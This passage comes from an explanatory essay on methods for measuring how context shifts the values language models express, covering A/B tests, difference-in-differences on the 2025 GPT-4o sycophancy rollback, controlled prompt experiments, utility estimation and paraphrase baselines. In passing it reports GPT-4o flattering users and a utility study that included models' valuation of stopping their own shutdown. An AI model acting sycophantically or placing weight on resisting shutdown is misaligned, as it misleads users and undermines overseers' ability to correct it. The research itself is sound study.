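But a company can randomize only what it controls, such as the model, the system prompt or the use of stored memory, all of which may change the values a model expresses. It can't make a randomly chosen half of its users ask about their relationships. An A/B test can therefore answer the question about healthy boundaries only indirectly, for example by comparing two system prompts among people who chose to ask for relationship advice.

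Some tests are also unethical or impractical. As Kireyev points out, testing the effect of refusals would mean deliberately answering risky requests the model would otherwise turn down. Businesses that rent a model from another company usually can't adjust how often it refuses, and nobody can go back and run a test on users from 2023.

Even a small randomized experiment can be worth running. Jin and Syrgkanis study how to compare models by user ratings. A user who likes concise prose may choose a model known for it and also rate its summaries more highly, so logged ratings reflect both the model and the users who choose it. They prove that, under their assumptions, a small experiment that overrides users' choice of model, combined with rerunning the models on recorded prompts, is enough for a fair comparison. The large log adds precision but isn't needed to remove the bias. The problem is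 milder for expressed values, because a labeller that reads only the response doesn't share the user's tastes.

Where nobody ran an experiment, a change to the product can sometimes serve as one. Companies often release a change to some users before others, in a *staged rollout*. If the order is random, the rollout works like an A/B test. If it isn't, analysts can use *difference-in-differences*, which compares how much each group changed:

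effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before).

Group A received the change and group B did not. The groups may differ from the start, as free and paying users surely do. The method requires only that, without the change, both groups would have shifted by the same amount.

In its basic form, this calculation needs four rates and no individual conversations, so it suits logs that a company will share only as statistics. Anthropic did something similar for METR, one of the outside groups that received its aggregate data. It sampled Claude Code conversations from before and after a model release so that METR could compare usage. METR's early results suggest that newer models save more time. But without a second group, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the new model's effect from the effects of anything else that changed that month. Each of Anthropic's studies also draws its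 own random sample, so researchers can't follow the same users across studies.

### The GPT-4o update as a natural experiment

The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic allows several comparisons within a week. OpenAI published the timeline, and The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) adds that free users got the old model back before paying users did.

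| Date in 2025 | Change | What a comparison could measure |
|---|---|---|
| 24–25 April | The updated model reached users | Combined effect of everything in the update |
| Late on 27 April | OpenAI changed the system prompt | Effect of new instructions on the updated model |
| 28–29 April | The old model returned, to free users first | Combined effect of withdrawing the update |

The change of 27 April is the most relevant to whether context affects expressed values, because it altered the system prompt, which is part of the context. If the model stayed the same that night, an analyst could attribute a sudden fall in flattery to the new instructions. But the change came late on a Sunday and the full rollback began on Monday, so the analyst would have to compare weekend conversations with those from a few hours at the start of the working week, when people presumably ask for different things.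 Using the same hours of the previous week as a baseline would help.

The launch has a similar problem. It finished on a Friday, so the first full days with the new model were a weekend, and the previous weekend would be a better comparison than the previous Wednesday.

The rollback allows a difference-in-differences estimate. Suppose the share of flattering replies fell overnight from 30% to 15% for free users and from 28% to 25% for paying users, who still had the updated model. The estimated effect of the rollback would be −15 − (−3) = −12 percentage points. The three-point fall among paying users would reflect whatever affected everyone that night, such as a change in what people were asking.

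This estimate depends on free and paying users changing in the same way if there had been no rollback, and it is not certain that they would have. The model's flattery was public knowledge by then, and some people may have sent it absurd ideas to see whether it would praise them. If free users did this more than paying users, or at different times, the estimate would be wrong. The window was also short, because the whole rollback took about 24 hours.

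Controlling for topic might not fix this, because the rollback itself could change the topics. People may bring fewer personal plans to a model that no longer praises them. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) shows that including such a control and dropping it are both hard to justify. Including it is valid only if the change being studied didn't affect it, and dropping it is valid only if it is unrelated to how the outcome would have developed without that change.

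None of these comparisons could show which part of the update caused the flattery. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI initially thought that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It particularly suspected a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. All these changes reached users at once, so conversation logs cannot separate their effects. Separating them would require testing versions of the model with one change removed at a time.

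OpenAI's A/B tests before the launch could have provided the cleanest evidence. The tests measured whether users liked the responses. If OpenAI had also labelled the responses in both groups for flattery, it could have estimated the update's effect on sycophancy directly, without adjusting for who was writing or what they asked, because assignment was random.

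## How does a controlled prompt experiment test the effect of context?

In a controlled prompt experiment, researchers write the prompts themselves, so unlike a company running an A/B test, they can also choose what the prompts are about.

### From pairs of prompts to an average effect

Researchers could use a controlled prompt experiment to test whether a model is more likely to express healthy boundaries as a value when a user asks about a partner instead of a flatmate.

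1. Choose a base set of prompts, such as 100 complaints about someone the user lives with. In one, the person reads the user's messages. In another, the person keeps borrowing money.
2. Write two versions of each prompt that differ only in whether the person is a flatmate or a romantic partner.
3. Fix the exact model version, the system prompt and settings such as the temperature. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, so it is safer to alternate between the two versions than to finish one before starting the other.
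4. Run each version many times, with a new conversation for every run.
5. Label each response for the value, preferably with a labeller that can't see which version produced it.
6. For each prompt, subtract the flatmate rate from the partner rate, then average these differences over all the prompts.

As a formula, the estimate is

estimated effect = (1/n) Σ (p̂ᵢ₁ − p̂ᵢ₀),

where n is the number of base prompts, p̂ᵢ₁ is the share of responses to the partner version of prompt i that express the value, and p̂ᵢ₀ is the same share for the flatmate version.

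Repeated runs matter even at a low temperature, because a model can still give different answers to the same prompt. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predict which emoji belonged to a tweet, five times per tweet, at a temperature of 0.2. For more than half of the tweets, the five answers were not all the same. Both models were highly consistent on a mathematical task.

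Adding prompts usually improves the estimate more than adding runs per prompt. Suppose the rates for the two versions are around 10% and 40%, and the true effect varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.15. With ten prompts and 100 runs of each version per prompt, the average effect has a standard error of about 0.05. With 100 prompts and ten runs of each version per prompt, the total number of runs is the same, but the standard error falls to about 0.024 because the design samples the variation between prompts much better. This calculation treats the prompts as a random sample from a larger set, which is only reasonable if the researchers chose them that way.

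Every base prompt appears in both groups, so differences between types of user can't confound the comparison. In the earlier invented example, some users' therapy vocabulary made partners seem to matter in the log. In the experiment, prompts with that vocabulary have a rate of 40% in both groups and other prompts have a rate of 5% in both, so the estimated effect is correctly zero. The main advantage over adjusting a log is that researchers don't need to record who uses therapy vocabulary, or even suspect that it matters.

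User type can still affect the size of the average effect. If the word "partner" made a difference only in prompts written by teenagers, the average would depend on how many of the base prompts teenagers wrote. The design also relies on each edit changing only the intended feature, which is hard to ensure.

### Fifteen countries and five writing tasks

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, ran a controlled prompt experiment with five models and over 1.2 million choices between two options. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They varied the task the model was performing while it chose: writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. A fifth, "neutral" version contained only the question.

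In the first half of the study, the models compared countries. Each prompt began with a line naming the writing task, followed by a question, such as which of two countries has better vibes, and an instruction to reason within the task before choosing. The model could use up to 768 tokens to reason. The comparisons covered 15 countries and six questions, four subjective (vibes, beautiful people, cool people, interesting culture) and two objective (democracy, life expectancy). The researchers gave every model each pair of countries 20 times in each context, each time in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. Their main test used only the choices that stayed the same when the order changed, about 80% of the total.

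A choice between two countries expresses a much narrower range of values than a page of advice does. But researchers don't need a labeller model to interpret the choice, so the labelling errors that affect log studies rarely arise.

For each model and each question, the researchers compared every pair of contexts, making 300 comparisons in total. The choices differed significantly in 37% of comparisons overall, 40% of those on subjective questions and 31% of those on objective ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with significant differences in 33 of 60 comparisons, and Llama-3.1-8B was the least, with 15.

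The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B with reworded instructions ("composing" a Reddit post, for example) and at several temperatures, to see whether any change to a prompt would have a similar effect.

| What changed for Llama-3.3-70B | Cells with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Writing task | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Wording of the instructions | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

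These counts are not corrected for the number of tests, and about 5% of cells would be significant by chance alone. So the test detected no effect of temperature, and three cells out of 30 is weak evidence of an effect of wording. A second test, which used each country's rank and corrected for the number of comparisons, gave similar proportions, with 35.6% of cells significant for the writing task and 8.9% for wording.

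The share of significant cells measures how often the researchers could detect a difference, not how large the differences were. In one check, they reran Llama-3.3-70B without the reasoning step, and the number of significant cells rose from 22 to 41, even though one of the main effects of context, described below, shrank by about half. The model's choices were more consistent without reasoning, so even smaller differences became detectable.

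The size of the shifts is easier to judge from the gap between the Global North and the Global South. An earlier study by Kerche and colleagues had asked GPT-4o-mini to compare places and concluded that it systematically favours rich, Western ones. Trhlik and colleagues measured this by subtracting the average rank of the seven Northern countries from the average rank of the eight Southern ones. A gap of 7.5 would mean that every Northern country ranked above every Southern one, and a gap of zero would mean no overall difference. On the two objective questions, Llama-3.3-70B's gap was 7.5 in every context. On the subjective questions, it depended on the writing task:

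| Context | North–South gap, original wording | North–South gap, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.68 | 2.41 |
| News article | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Reddit post | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| School essay | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Vlog script | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Rewording the instructions moved the gap by at most a third of a place, but going from the neutral version to a vlog script moved it by two places, or by one place without the reasoning step. This is good evidence that the writing task affects the gap more than the exact wording of the instructions does, at least for this model and these questions. However, the rewording replaced only a few words in each prompt, so it doesn't show what a larger change of wording would do.

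On average across the five models, the gap varied between contexts by 1.9 places on subjective questions and 0.4 on objective ones. The direction of the bias also differed between models. On subjective questions, the Mistral, Qwen and Claude models leaned towards the Global South, so the bias that Kerche and colleagues reported isn't common to all language models.

### Do models have stable utilities?

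The second half of the study addresses a stronger claim, that coherent value systems emerge in language models. Trhlik and colleagues describe and partly repeat the work behind this claim by Mazeika and colleagues, who asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from about 500 outcomes, such as receiving money or saving lives. A model's choices fit together well enough to assign each outcome a *utility*, a number that represents how strongly the model favours it. The choices fit together better in larger models, and they still fit together when the researchers translated the prompts into seven languages, rephrased them, or added unrelated text.

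The utilities come from a *Thurstonian* model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats each outcome as having an average appeal, μ, and a spread, σ. Each time the language model compares two outcomes, it behaves as if it drew a score for each at random from around its average and picked the higher one. The probability of choosing A over B is then

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

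where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two averages are equal, each outcome wins half the time. If A's average is higher by exactly the combined spread in the denominator, A wins 84% of the time. Researchers run this reasoning backwards. They count how often each outcome beats each other one, then find the averages and spreads that best reproduce the counts.

Trhlik and colleagues did this for 50 outcomes in the same five contexts, with a separate set of utilities for each context. The outcomes ranged from owing someone $1 to a nuclear war, and included preventing one death in each of seven world regions, saving 100 elephants, and the model stopping an attempt to shut it down. In every context, "no change" had a utility of zero, which gave the contexts a common reference point.

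The overall ranking of outcomes barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between two contexts, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But 60.8% of outcomes differed significantly in rank between at least one pair of contexts. Each outcome had ten chances to be counted, one for each pair. When one outcome was compared between two contexts, its rank differed significantly 21.9% of the time, and the average shift was 2.5 places out of 50.

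The shifts were most common for animal welfare (34% of comparisons) and human life (24%), and least common for world events (7%). For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI system from modifying itself above preventing one death in six of the seven regions when writing a school essay, in two when writing a vlog script, and in none in the other three contexts.

*Exchange rates* between outcomes varied more across contexts than ranks did. Trhlik and colleagues calculated these rates by dividing one outcome's utility by another's in each context. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged over the five models. This ratio ranged from 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

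One reason to read the 2.47 cautiously is that it compares the largest of five values with the smallest. The typical shift between two contexts was 1.55-fold. Ratios are also unstable when the lower number is close to zero, which happens when a model treats an outcome as little better or worse than no change. If the utility of receiving $1 fell from 0.2 to 0.1, every exchange rate against it would double. The size of the shift depends on the procedure too. When the researchers reran Qwen without the reasoning step, its median fell from 2.33 to 1.36.

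The exchange rate between money and human life seems more robust. When a life was measured against $1 million or $100 million, the rate varied between contexts by a median factor of 1.89, and the rerun of Qwen gave a similar 1.79. The rate compares utilities rather than dollar amounts, so a life with twice the utility of $1 million needn't be worth $2 million to the model.

Mazeika and colleagues are right that the choices have structure. The broad order, with lives above money and money above debt, held in all five writing tasks. This is a fairly easy test to pass, since almost any sensible ranking puts a nuclear war near the bottom and a cure for Alzheimer's disease near the top. A set of utilities can also be perfectly coherent within one context, and the new experiment doesn't contradict that.

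A single set of numbers does not describe a model in every context. An exchange rate between lives and money that holds for bare questions may be off by a factor of nearly two when the same model is writing a vlog script. The finer rankings also depend on context, although some of the changes are smaller than they seem. Seven of the outcomes differ only in the region where a death is averted, so their utilities are probably close together and small changes can reorder them. The self-preservation category has only four outcomes, so moving one of them two places would be enough to lower the correlation to 0.40, Mistral's lowest in that category. The checks on wording and temperature covered only the questions about countries, so they don't allow an equally direct comparison of how context and rephrasing affect the utilities.

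Zhang, Chen and colleagues defend a version of the view that a model's values are stable. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the answers on the same ten-dimensional map of values as those of 95,000 people from the World Values Survey. The more advanced models clustered tightly at the edge of the human range, and the researchers call this cluster a value core. The answers of 11 of 21 representative models varied less than those of any national group of people. This result is compatible with the shifts between writing tasks, because a model's answers can change order while staying within a small region of the map.

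Neither kind of evidence can show whether a change of context alters what a model prefers or only what it infers the user wants. A model that favours livelier countries in a vlog script may be writing what vloggers tend to say, much as it writes devoutly when asked for a prayer. Trhlik and colleagues leave this question open and point out that the expressed preferences change in either case.

Forced choices may also make context look more important than it is in ordinary writing. In an exploratory experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write freely on 100 topics in the same five contexts, then used classifiers to score the texts for emotions and personality traits. The models' ranking on each trait changed with the context, but the scores stayed close together, with a median difference of 0.3 percentage points. The classifiers didn't measure values, so context could affect advice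 about a partner differently than it affected the results of either experiment.

### No prompt is neutral

A language model always responds to some text. A bare question is an unusual one, and the model has to continue it in some style. Yet earlier studies of this kind mostly used the bare question and treated the answer as the model's own preference.

In the experiment with countries, the neutral version gave results near one end of the range. Only the Reddit post produced utilities that differed more from those in the other contexts. The models' reasoning in the neutral context was formal, like a school essay, and more hedged than in any other context. All five models also leaned further towards the Global North in the neutral context than in their average context, so an audit that uses only bare questions will tend to overstate how much they favour the North in everyday writing tasks.

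The choice of baseline also determines which contexts appear to have an effect. Writing a news article changes Llama-3.3-70B's North–South gap by a negligible 0.07 places relative to the neutral version, but by 1.94 places relative to the vlog script. Both figures are correct, so "the effect of writing a news article" is ambiguous unless the baseline is named.

Researchers can address this by naming both versions of the prompt whenever they report an effect, or by reporting how far each context's result is from the average across all contexts. For a question about deployment, the best baseline is often what people would otherwise have written, rather than a stripped-down question that nobody would send.

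### Changing several features at once

A vlog script is less formal than a news article, uses the first person, and has a different audience. Trhlik and colleagues changed all of these together when they changed the writing task, so their results can't show which one changed the ranking. The Reddit post was also informal but had a much smaller effect on Llama-3.3-70B's North–South gap. The vlog's use of the first person might explain the difference, but so might the fact that people read Reddit posts and watch vlogs.

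A *factorial design* separates the effects of a prompt's features by testing every combination of them. For example, if each prompt can be formal or informal, in first or third person, and for a public or private audience, it has eight versions.

Factorial designs also reveal *interactions*, where the effect of one feature depends on another. In this invented example, researchers test the flatmate and partner versions with and without a system prompt that tells the model to act as a supportive coach. The cells give the share of responses that express healthy boundaries.

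| | Flatmate | Partner | Effect of "partner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 10% | 40% | +30 points |
| Coaching system prompt | 35% | 45% | +10 points |

The interaction is the difference between the two effects, 10 − 30 = −20 points. Two separate experiments would not have revealed it. They would have shown that "partner" adds 30 points and the coaching prompt adds 25, and adding both to the 10% baseline gives 65% for the combination. The actual rate is 45%, perhaps because the coaching prompt already brings up boundaries in many conversations.

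In a two-by-two design with equal numbers of runs in each cell, the standard error of the interaction is about twice that of either average effect, so estimating the interaction with the same precision takes about four times as many runs.

The number of combinations also grows quickly. Six features with three options each would give 729 versions of every prompt. Survey researchers who face this problem use a *conjoint design*, in which each respondent sees a few descriptions with the features drawn at random. In a prompt experiment, the computer would draw the relationship, tone, language and other features at random for each prompt. The average effect of "partner" is then the rate among prompts that drew "partner" minus the rate among those that drew "flatmate". This comparison is fair because random draws give both groups about the same mix of tones, languages and other features.

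That mix changes the result. In the invented example, the average effect of "partner" would be 20 points if half of the prompts were assigned the coaching system prompt, but 12 if 90% were. Researchers therefore need to choose the mix deliberately, ideally to match the conversations they care about. They also have to exclude combinations that make no sense, such as a complaint about a partner paired with a system prompt for correcting code.

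*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) examined whether AI models show consideration for other AI models they work with. Its results show how much variation an average can hide. The researchers tested each of five models as the responder, whose behaviour they measured, with each of the same five as the recipient, in seven settings. In one setting, a subagent, meaning a model working under the responder's direction, received abusive comments on its code, and the researchers looked at whether the responder would comfort it. In another, the responder could give up places in a queue so that the recipient could run its jobs.

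Averaged over all responders, Gemini received the best treatment and Grok the worst. But the effect of the recipient's identity depended on the responder. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for recipients from their own model family than for others, while Grok 4.3 showed less. The differences between own-family and other-family recipients reached 13 percentage points when averaged over settings. Within a single setting, one responder's rates for different recipients differed by up to 75 points. A study with only one responder could have concluded that models favour their own family, or that they don't, depending on which model it used.

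Some models also responded differently depending on their role. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 comforted the recipient in 43% of cases when they were managers, but in only 14% when they were peers of a model struggling with a proof. Kimi K3 offered comfort about equally often in both roles. Grok almost never did in either, but it was the most willing to give up its places in the queue. Measuring only comforting words would not have revealed that willingness, so choosing which outcomes to measure matters as much as choosing which features to vary.

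These comparisons are less controlled than the one between a flatmate and a partner. The manager and peer settings differ in the task and in what has gone wrong, as well as in the role. When a different model plays the recipient, the recipient's behaviour may change along with its name. Researchers could separate the effects of name and behaviour with another factorial design, for example by telling the responder that a Gemini recipient is Claude.

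Some features naturally have more than two levels, and testing several shows whether an effect grows steadily or appears only past a certain point. *HarvestBench* (2026), a game that tests whether models will give something up to avoid killing animals, varies how much they must give up. Some models run over animals even when sparing them requires no sacrifice. Cassel and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 showed more regard when it had to give up less to help.

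In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when two values conflict. They took 12 pairs of opposed values, such as security and self-direction, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. For each pair, they wrote one public, one professional and one personal scenario. Each of the 36 scenarios appeared under several conditions, with five questions per condition, making 1,440 questions in total. Ten models answered every question, and GPT-4o scored how far each answer reflected a given value.

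In one set of conditions, the prompt asked the model to take the side of a stakeholder. For example, in a scenario about mass surveillance to prevent terrorism, the model might argue as a security official or as a civil-rights activist. For each model and each of Schwartz's ten values, the researchers checked whether the score was highest when the role favoured the value, lowest when the role opposed it, and in between when there was no role. This order held in 93 of 100 cases, whereas random scores would produce it in about 17. The models clearly follow such roles, but this is less surprising than a shift caused by the writing task, because the prompt more or less tells the model which value to support.

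The researchers also compared these answers with the models' responses to a standard questionnaire that asks about values in the abstract. All ten models gave benevolence and tradition higher priority in concrete conflicts than on the questionnaire, by an average of 0.64 and 0.78 points on a six-point scale. Nine gave conformity lower priority, by an average of 0.99 points. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues interpret this as a move from ideals to pragmatism. But the questionnaire and the scenarios differ in format as well as concreteness, and either difference could have contributed to the shift.

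The conditions are also less closely matched than they look. GPT-4o turned each scenario into a full story, and the stories within a single condition shared little vocabulary. Researchers comparing two conditions are therefore comparing different stories about the same conflict, and must rely on the differences between stories to average out. Each question also included only one kind of intervention. In the study, time pressure and high stakes moved models towards security, and assigned roles moved them towards whatever the role favoured. Because no question combined the two, the study can't show whether a model asked to argue as a civil-rights activist would still do so under pressure.

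## Does a prompt edit change only what it is meant to change?

Replacing "flatmate" with "partner" in a prompt changes more than the relationship, even though it is only one word. "Partner" can also mean a business partner. Other details may have to change too. A complaint about a flatmate might mention the lock on the user's bedroom door, which would be strange in a complaint about a partner. If researchers remove the lock to avoid this, they have changed two things.

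A language model receives only text, so researchers can't change a feature of a prompt without also changing its words, and often its length or tone. Statisticians call such an edit a *compound treatment* because it combines the feature of interest with the words that convey it.

The choice of wording would not matter if every reasonable way of putting a feature into words had the same effect on the outcome, a condition called *treatment variation irrelevance*. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model expresses honesty more often when the user values honesty. They could add "Honesty matters to me", "I can't stand liars" or "Be straight with me" to the prompt. If the model expressed honesty in 20% of its responses without any addition, and in 30%, 25% and 60% with these three sentences, the effect would be 10, 5 or 40 percentage points depending on the wording. The third effect may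 be larger because "Be straight with me" is also an instruction to the model. There would then be no single effect of a user valuing honesty, and researchers would have to specify which wording they meant.

Researchers can limit their claim to one wording, or try many wordings and report whether the result holds across them. They can also test whether the edit changes the output more than a rewording with the same meaning does. *Compared to What?* takes this last approach.

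### Swapping a patient's gender

The study tested two versions of the DeepSeek-R1 model on 919 multiple-choice questions from medical exams. Each question described a patient and asked about the diagnosis, and the researchers had removed questions in which gender was medically relevant. When they swapped the patient's gender, the smaller model changed its answer 14.9% of the time.

That result may not reflect gender bias, because the model also changed its answer 14.1% of the time when the researchers left the gender alone and reworded one randomly chosen sentence. The difference of 0.8 points could easily be chance. The rate at which such rewording changes the answer is called a *paraphrase baseline*, and an edit's effect has to exceed it before anyone can attribute the change to the edited feature.

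The larger model changed its answer in 7.4% of cases after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase. This difference was statistically significant, so gender probably did affect its answers. But the gender-swap rate was only 1.4 percentage points above the paraphrase rate, so the effect was much smaller than one would assume from the 7.4% alone.

### Matching the paraphrase to the edit

A fair baseline for an edit is a paraphrase that changes about as much of the prompt. When Llama-3.1-8B decided whether patients could manage their condition at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of a prompt's tokens flipped 6% of its answers, and paraphrases that changed 60% flipped 14%. A mismatched baseline would therefore make a one-word edit look harmless next to a paraphrase of the whole prompt, or a long edit look powerful next to a one-word paraphrase.

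For each prompt, the method has four steps:

1. Count the tokens that the edit inserts, deletes or replaces, and divide by the number of tokens in the original prompt.
2. Have a language model paraphrase the original prompt, changing the same share of tokens. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point.
3. Measure how far the edit moves the model's answer from its answer to the original prompt, and do the same for the paraphrase.
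4. Subtract the paraphrase's figure from the edit's.

In one case, a 28-year-old woman reported a "somewhat intense ache" in her arms after sneezing. Swapping her gender changed one token out of 58, so the matched paraphrase also changed one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly".

The simplest measure for step 3 is whether the answer flips, but it misses smaller changes. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the most likely answer is still "yes". The researchers also used the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It ranges from 0, if they are identical, to 1, if they have no answers in common. The fall from 95% to 85% gives a divergence of about 0.02.

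With d as the divergence, step 4 gives

Δᵢ = d(original, edited) − d(original, paraphrased)

for prompt i. A paired t-test then assesses whether the average of these differences is greater than zero. Pairing helps because some prompts produce unstable answers whatever anyone changes, and this instability affects both terms.

### Five tests out of 120

*Compared to What?* applied the method to MedPerturb, a collection of medical cases that an earlier study had used to argue that a patient's gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence human experts. It repeated the analysis on 100 cases with the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. The models decided whether each patient could manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they needed resources such as lab tests.

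The four edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain phrases such as "I think", or added colourful language such as exclamations. Combining these edits with three questions, two models and five measures of change gave 120 tests. Only five were significant after a correction for the number of tests.

The five measures overlap, so counting the 24 combinations of edit, question and model is more informative. Two combinations had at least one significant result, and both involved colourful language and the smaller model. On the question about managing at home, colourful language flipped the smaller model's answer 17 percentage points more often than the matched paraphrases did.

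In a separate test, the researchers sampled ten answers to each prompt to see whether the edits changed the answers more than the model's randomness would.

| Edit | Combinations that exceeded sampling noise | Combinations that exceeded the paraphrase baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Gender removed | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Uncertain phrases added | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Colourful language added | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
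| Total | 14 of 24 | 2 of 24 |

Of the 14 combinations that exceeded sampling noise, 12 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. A study that checked only for sampling noise would have reported all 14 as effects of gender or style. Some of the drop from 14 to 2 may occur because the two columns use different statistics and the paraphrase test is more demanding. The researchers did not try to determine how much.

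The choice of baseline also matters. As well as paraphrasing, the researchers tried a much smaller change, adding the irrelevant sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." Colourful language flipped the smaller model's answers about managing at home 26 percentage points more often than the added sentence did, but 17 points more often than paraphrasing did. For the larger model, the differences were 10 and 2 points. The gender edits had no significant effect against either baseline.

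By this standard, the control in the writing-task experiment was incomplete. Trhlik and colleagues tested one alternative wording of each task on one model. They did not report matching the share of tokens changed by rewording to the share changed by switching tasks. Both kinds of edit replace only a few words, so the mismatch may be small, but a single alternative wording can't show how much results vary across wordings.

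### Can the method find real effects?

A test that rejects almost everything may be too strict, so the researchers checked theirs by swapping the patient's gender again and asking, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model's answer flipped in 87% of cases and the larger model's in 96%, both at least 84 percentage points more often than with a paraphrase. The researchers also made the patient one year older and asked the same question. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no effect beyond the baseline, and the fifth showed an effect that was only just significant.

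These checks show that the method detects very large effects and rarely produces false positives. A test on short biographies of professors and nurses shows that it can also detect small effects. The researchers swapped the gender in 4,472 biographies and asked two Qwen3 models whether each person was a professor or a nurse. They expected changing a man to a woman to make the models less likely to answer "professor".

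Since they had a direction in mind, they used a regression:

change in log-odds = β · d + error.

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "professor" to the probability of "nurse". The change is measured from the paraphrased biography to the gender-swapped one, and d is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. The estimate of β was about −0.5 for both models, and chance can't plausibly explain it. At even odds, a swap to female would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. But the models were usually so certain of the profession that swapping the gender flipped the larger model's answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. Counting only flipped answers might therefore have made the bias look negligible.

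Making swaps in both directions also cancels out any effect that both kinds of swap share, such as making a biography read slightly awkwardly. This is because, with equal numbers of each, β is half the difference between the average change for swaps to female and the average change for swaps to male. The same design would suit the flatmate and partner prompts. If rewriting "flatmate" as "partner" raised the rate of healthy boundaries by 25 points, and rewriting "partner" as "flatmate" lowered it by 15, the estimated effect of the relationship would be 20 points. The rewriting itself would add 5 points in both cases.

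### Size and direction

Most of the tests in *Compared to What?* compare the size of changes and ignore their direction, which can hide a consistent effect. Suppose that changing "flatmate" to "partner" adds 5 points to the rate of healthy boundaries in every prompt. Suppose also that any edit, including this one, moves the rate by another 10 points, up in half the prompts and down in the other half. The partner edit then changes the rate by +15 or −5 points, which is 10 points on average if we ignore the sign. A paraphrase changes it by +10 or −10 points, also 10 on average, so the two edits look the same. With the signs included, the partner edit raises the rate by an average of 5 points and the paraphrase by zero. A study of expressed values should usually compare signed changes, because the average effect is a signed quantity.

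The researchers also tested 14 changes to a person's gender, race or age on the two Llama models, using 70 scenarios from DiscrimEval, in which a model makes yes-or-no decisions about people. Earlier work had used DiscrimEval to report discrimination by Claude 2.0. None of the 14 changes had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase. This includes describing the person as Black instead of white, which raised the larger model's log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00, enough to move a probability of 50% to 73%.

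The researchers conclude that the models' response to demographics can't be distinguished from their response to a paraphrase. This is right for the size of the response, but they didn't test its direction here, because their regression suits edits with two opposite directions better than comparisons with a single reference person. If the paraphrases moved answers towards "yes" about as often as towards "no", an average shift of 1.00 in one direction could still reflect race. Comparing the signed averages would help show whether it does.

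Signed averages need a baseline too, because paraphrases can shift answers in a consistent direction. For example, a language model that writes every paraphrase may make all of them slightly more formal, and using more prompts would not average this out. The researchers also repeated an older study in which GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, decided whether to give patients pain treatment. Paraphrasing significantly changed the average probability of refusing treatment in all 28 comparisons, and 18 of these changes remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

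### What a null result leaves open

A paraphrase can change the meaning as well as the words. The woman whose arms hurt after sneezing had asked whether she should be worried. When the researchers requested a paraphrase to match a very long colourful edit, GPT-5.2 changed her question to whether she should "be worried or consider this urgent", which could easily affect whether a model advises her to go to a clinic. Changes like this make the baseline larger than it should be, so the test may miss real effects.

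The problem is probably worst for the style edits, where the number of tokens changed was more than half the length of a typical original prompt. The result for uncertain phrases is therefore weak evidence that such phrases don't matter. The gender edits usually changed only a few tokens, and paraphrases that swap a word or two are less likely to alter the meaning.

Large edits are also hard to match with paraphrases that change the same share of tokens. For the gender edits, 98% of the paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the target, but for edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 22% did. The paraphrases that missed all changed too few tokens, which makes the edits' effects look larger by comparison. The positive result for colourful language may therefore be slightly too large, although half of those paraphrases reached at least 97% of their target.

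A result that isn't significant may also come from too little data. For the smaller DeepSeek model, the published p-value implies that the 0.8-point difference between gender swaps and paraphrases has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a true difference of 3 points would be compatible with the result. There is also no good evidence that gender affected the larger model more. Only the larger model's result was significant, but the gap between its 1.4-point difference and the smaller model's 0.8 is well within the margin of error. MedPerturb has 100 cases, so it could miss even larger effects.

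The raw figure of 14.9% is still not a good measure of gender's effect. The null result means that the experiment did not separate the effect of gender from that of wording, though a larger experiment might.

### Comparing open-ended answers

The most sensitive measures in *Compared to What?* need the model's probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Relationship advice has no fixed set of answers, and companies often don't reveal token probabilities. Researchers who study expressed values therefore have to compare labelled responses from repeated runs.

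The test with ten sampled answers per prompt can be applied directly to a label that records whether a response expresses healthy boundaries, because the label, like the answers in that test, is either "yes" or "no". For each case, the researchers pooled the ten answers to the original prompt with the ten to the edited one, then divided them at random into two new groups of ten. They did this 10,000 times and counted how often the difference between the shuffled groups, averaged over all cases, was at least as large as the difference between the real ones.

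Measured rates are noisy, so both the edit and the paraphrase will appear to have an effect even if neither does. For example, if a model expresses healthy boundaries 25% of the time, two sets of ten runs of the same prompt will differ by about 15 percentage points on average. Researchers should therefore run the edited and paraphrased prompts equally often, so that noise inflates both measured effects by a similar amount.

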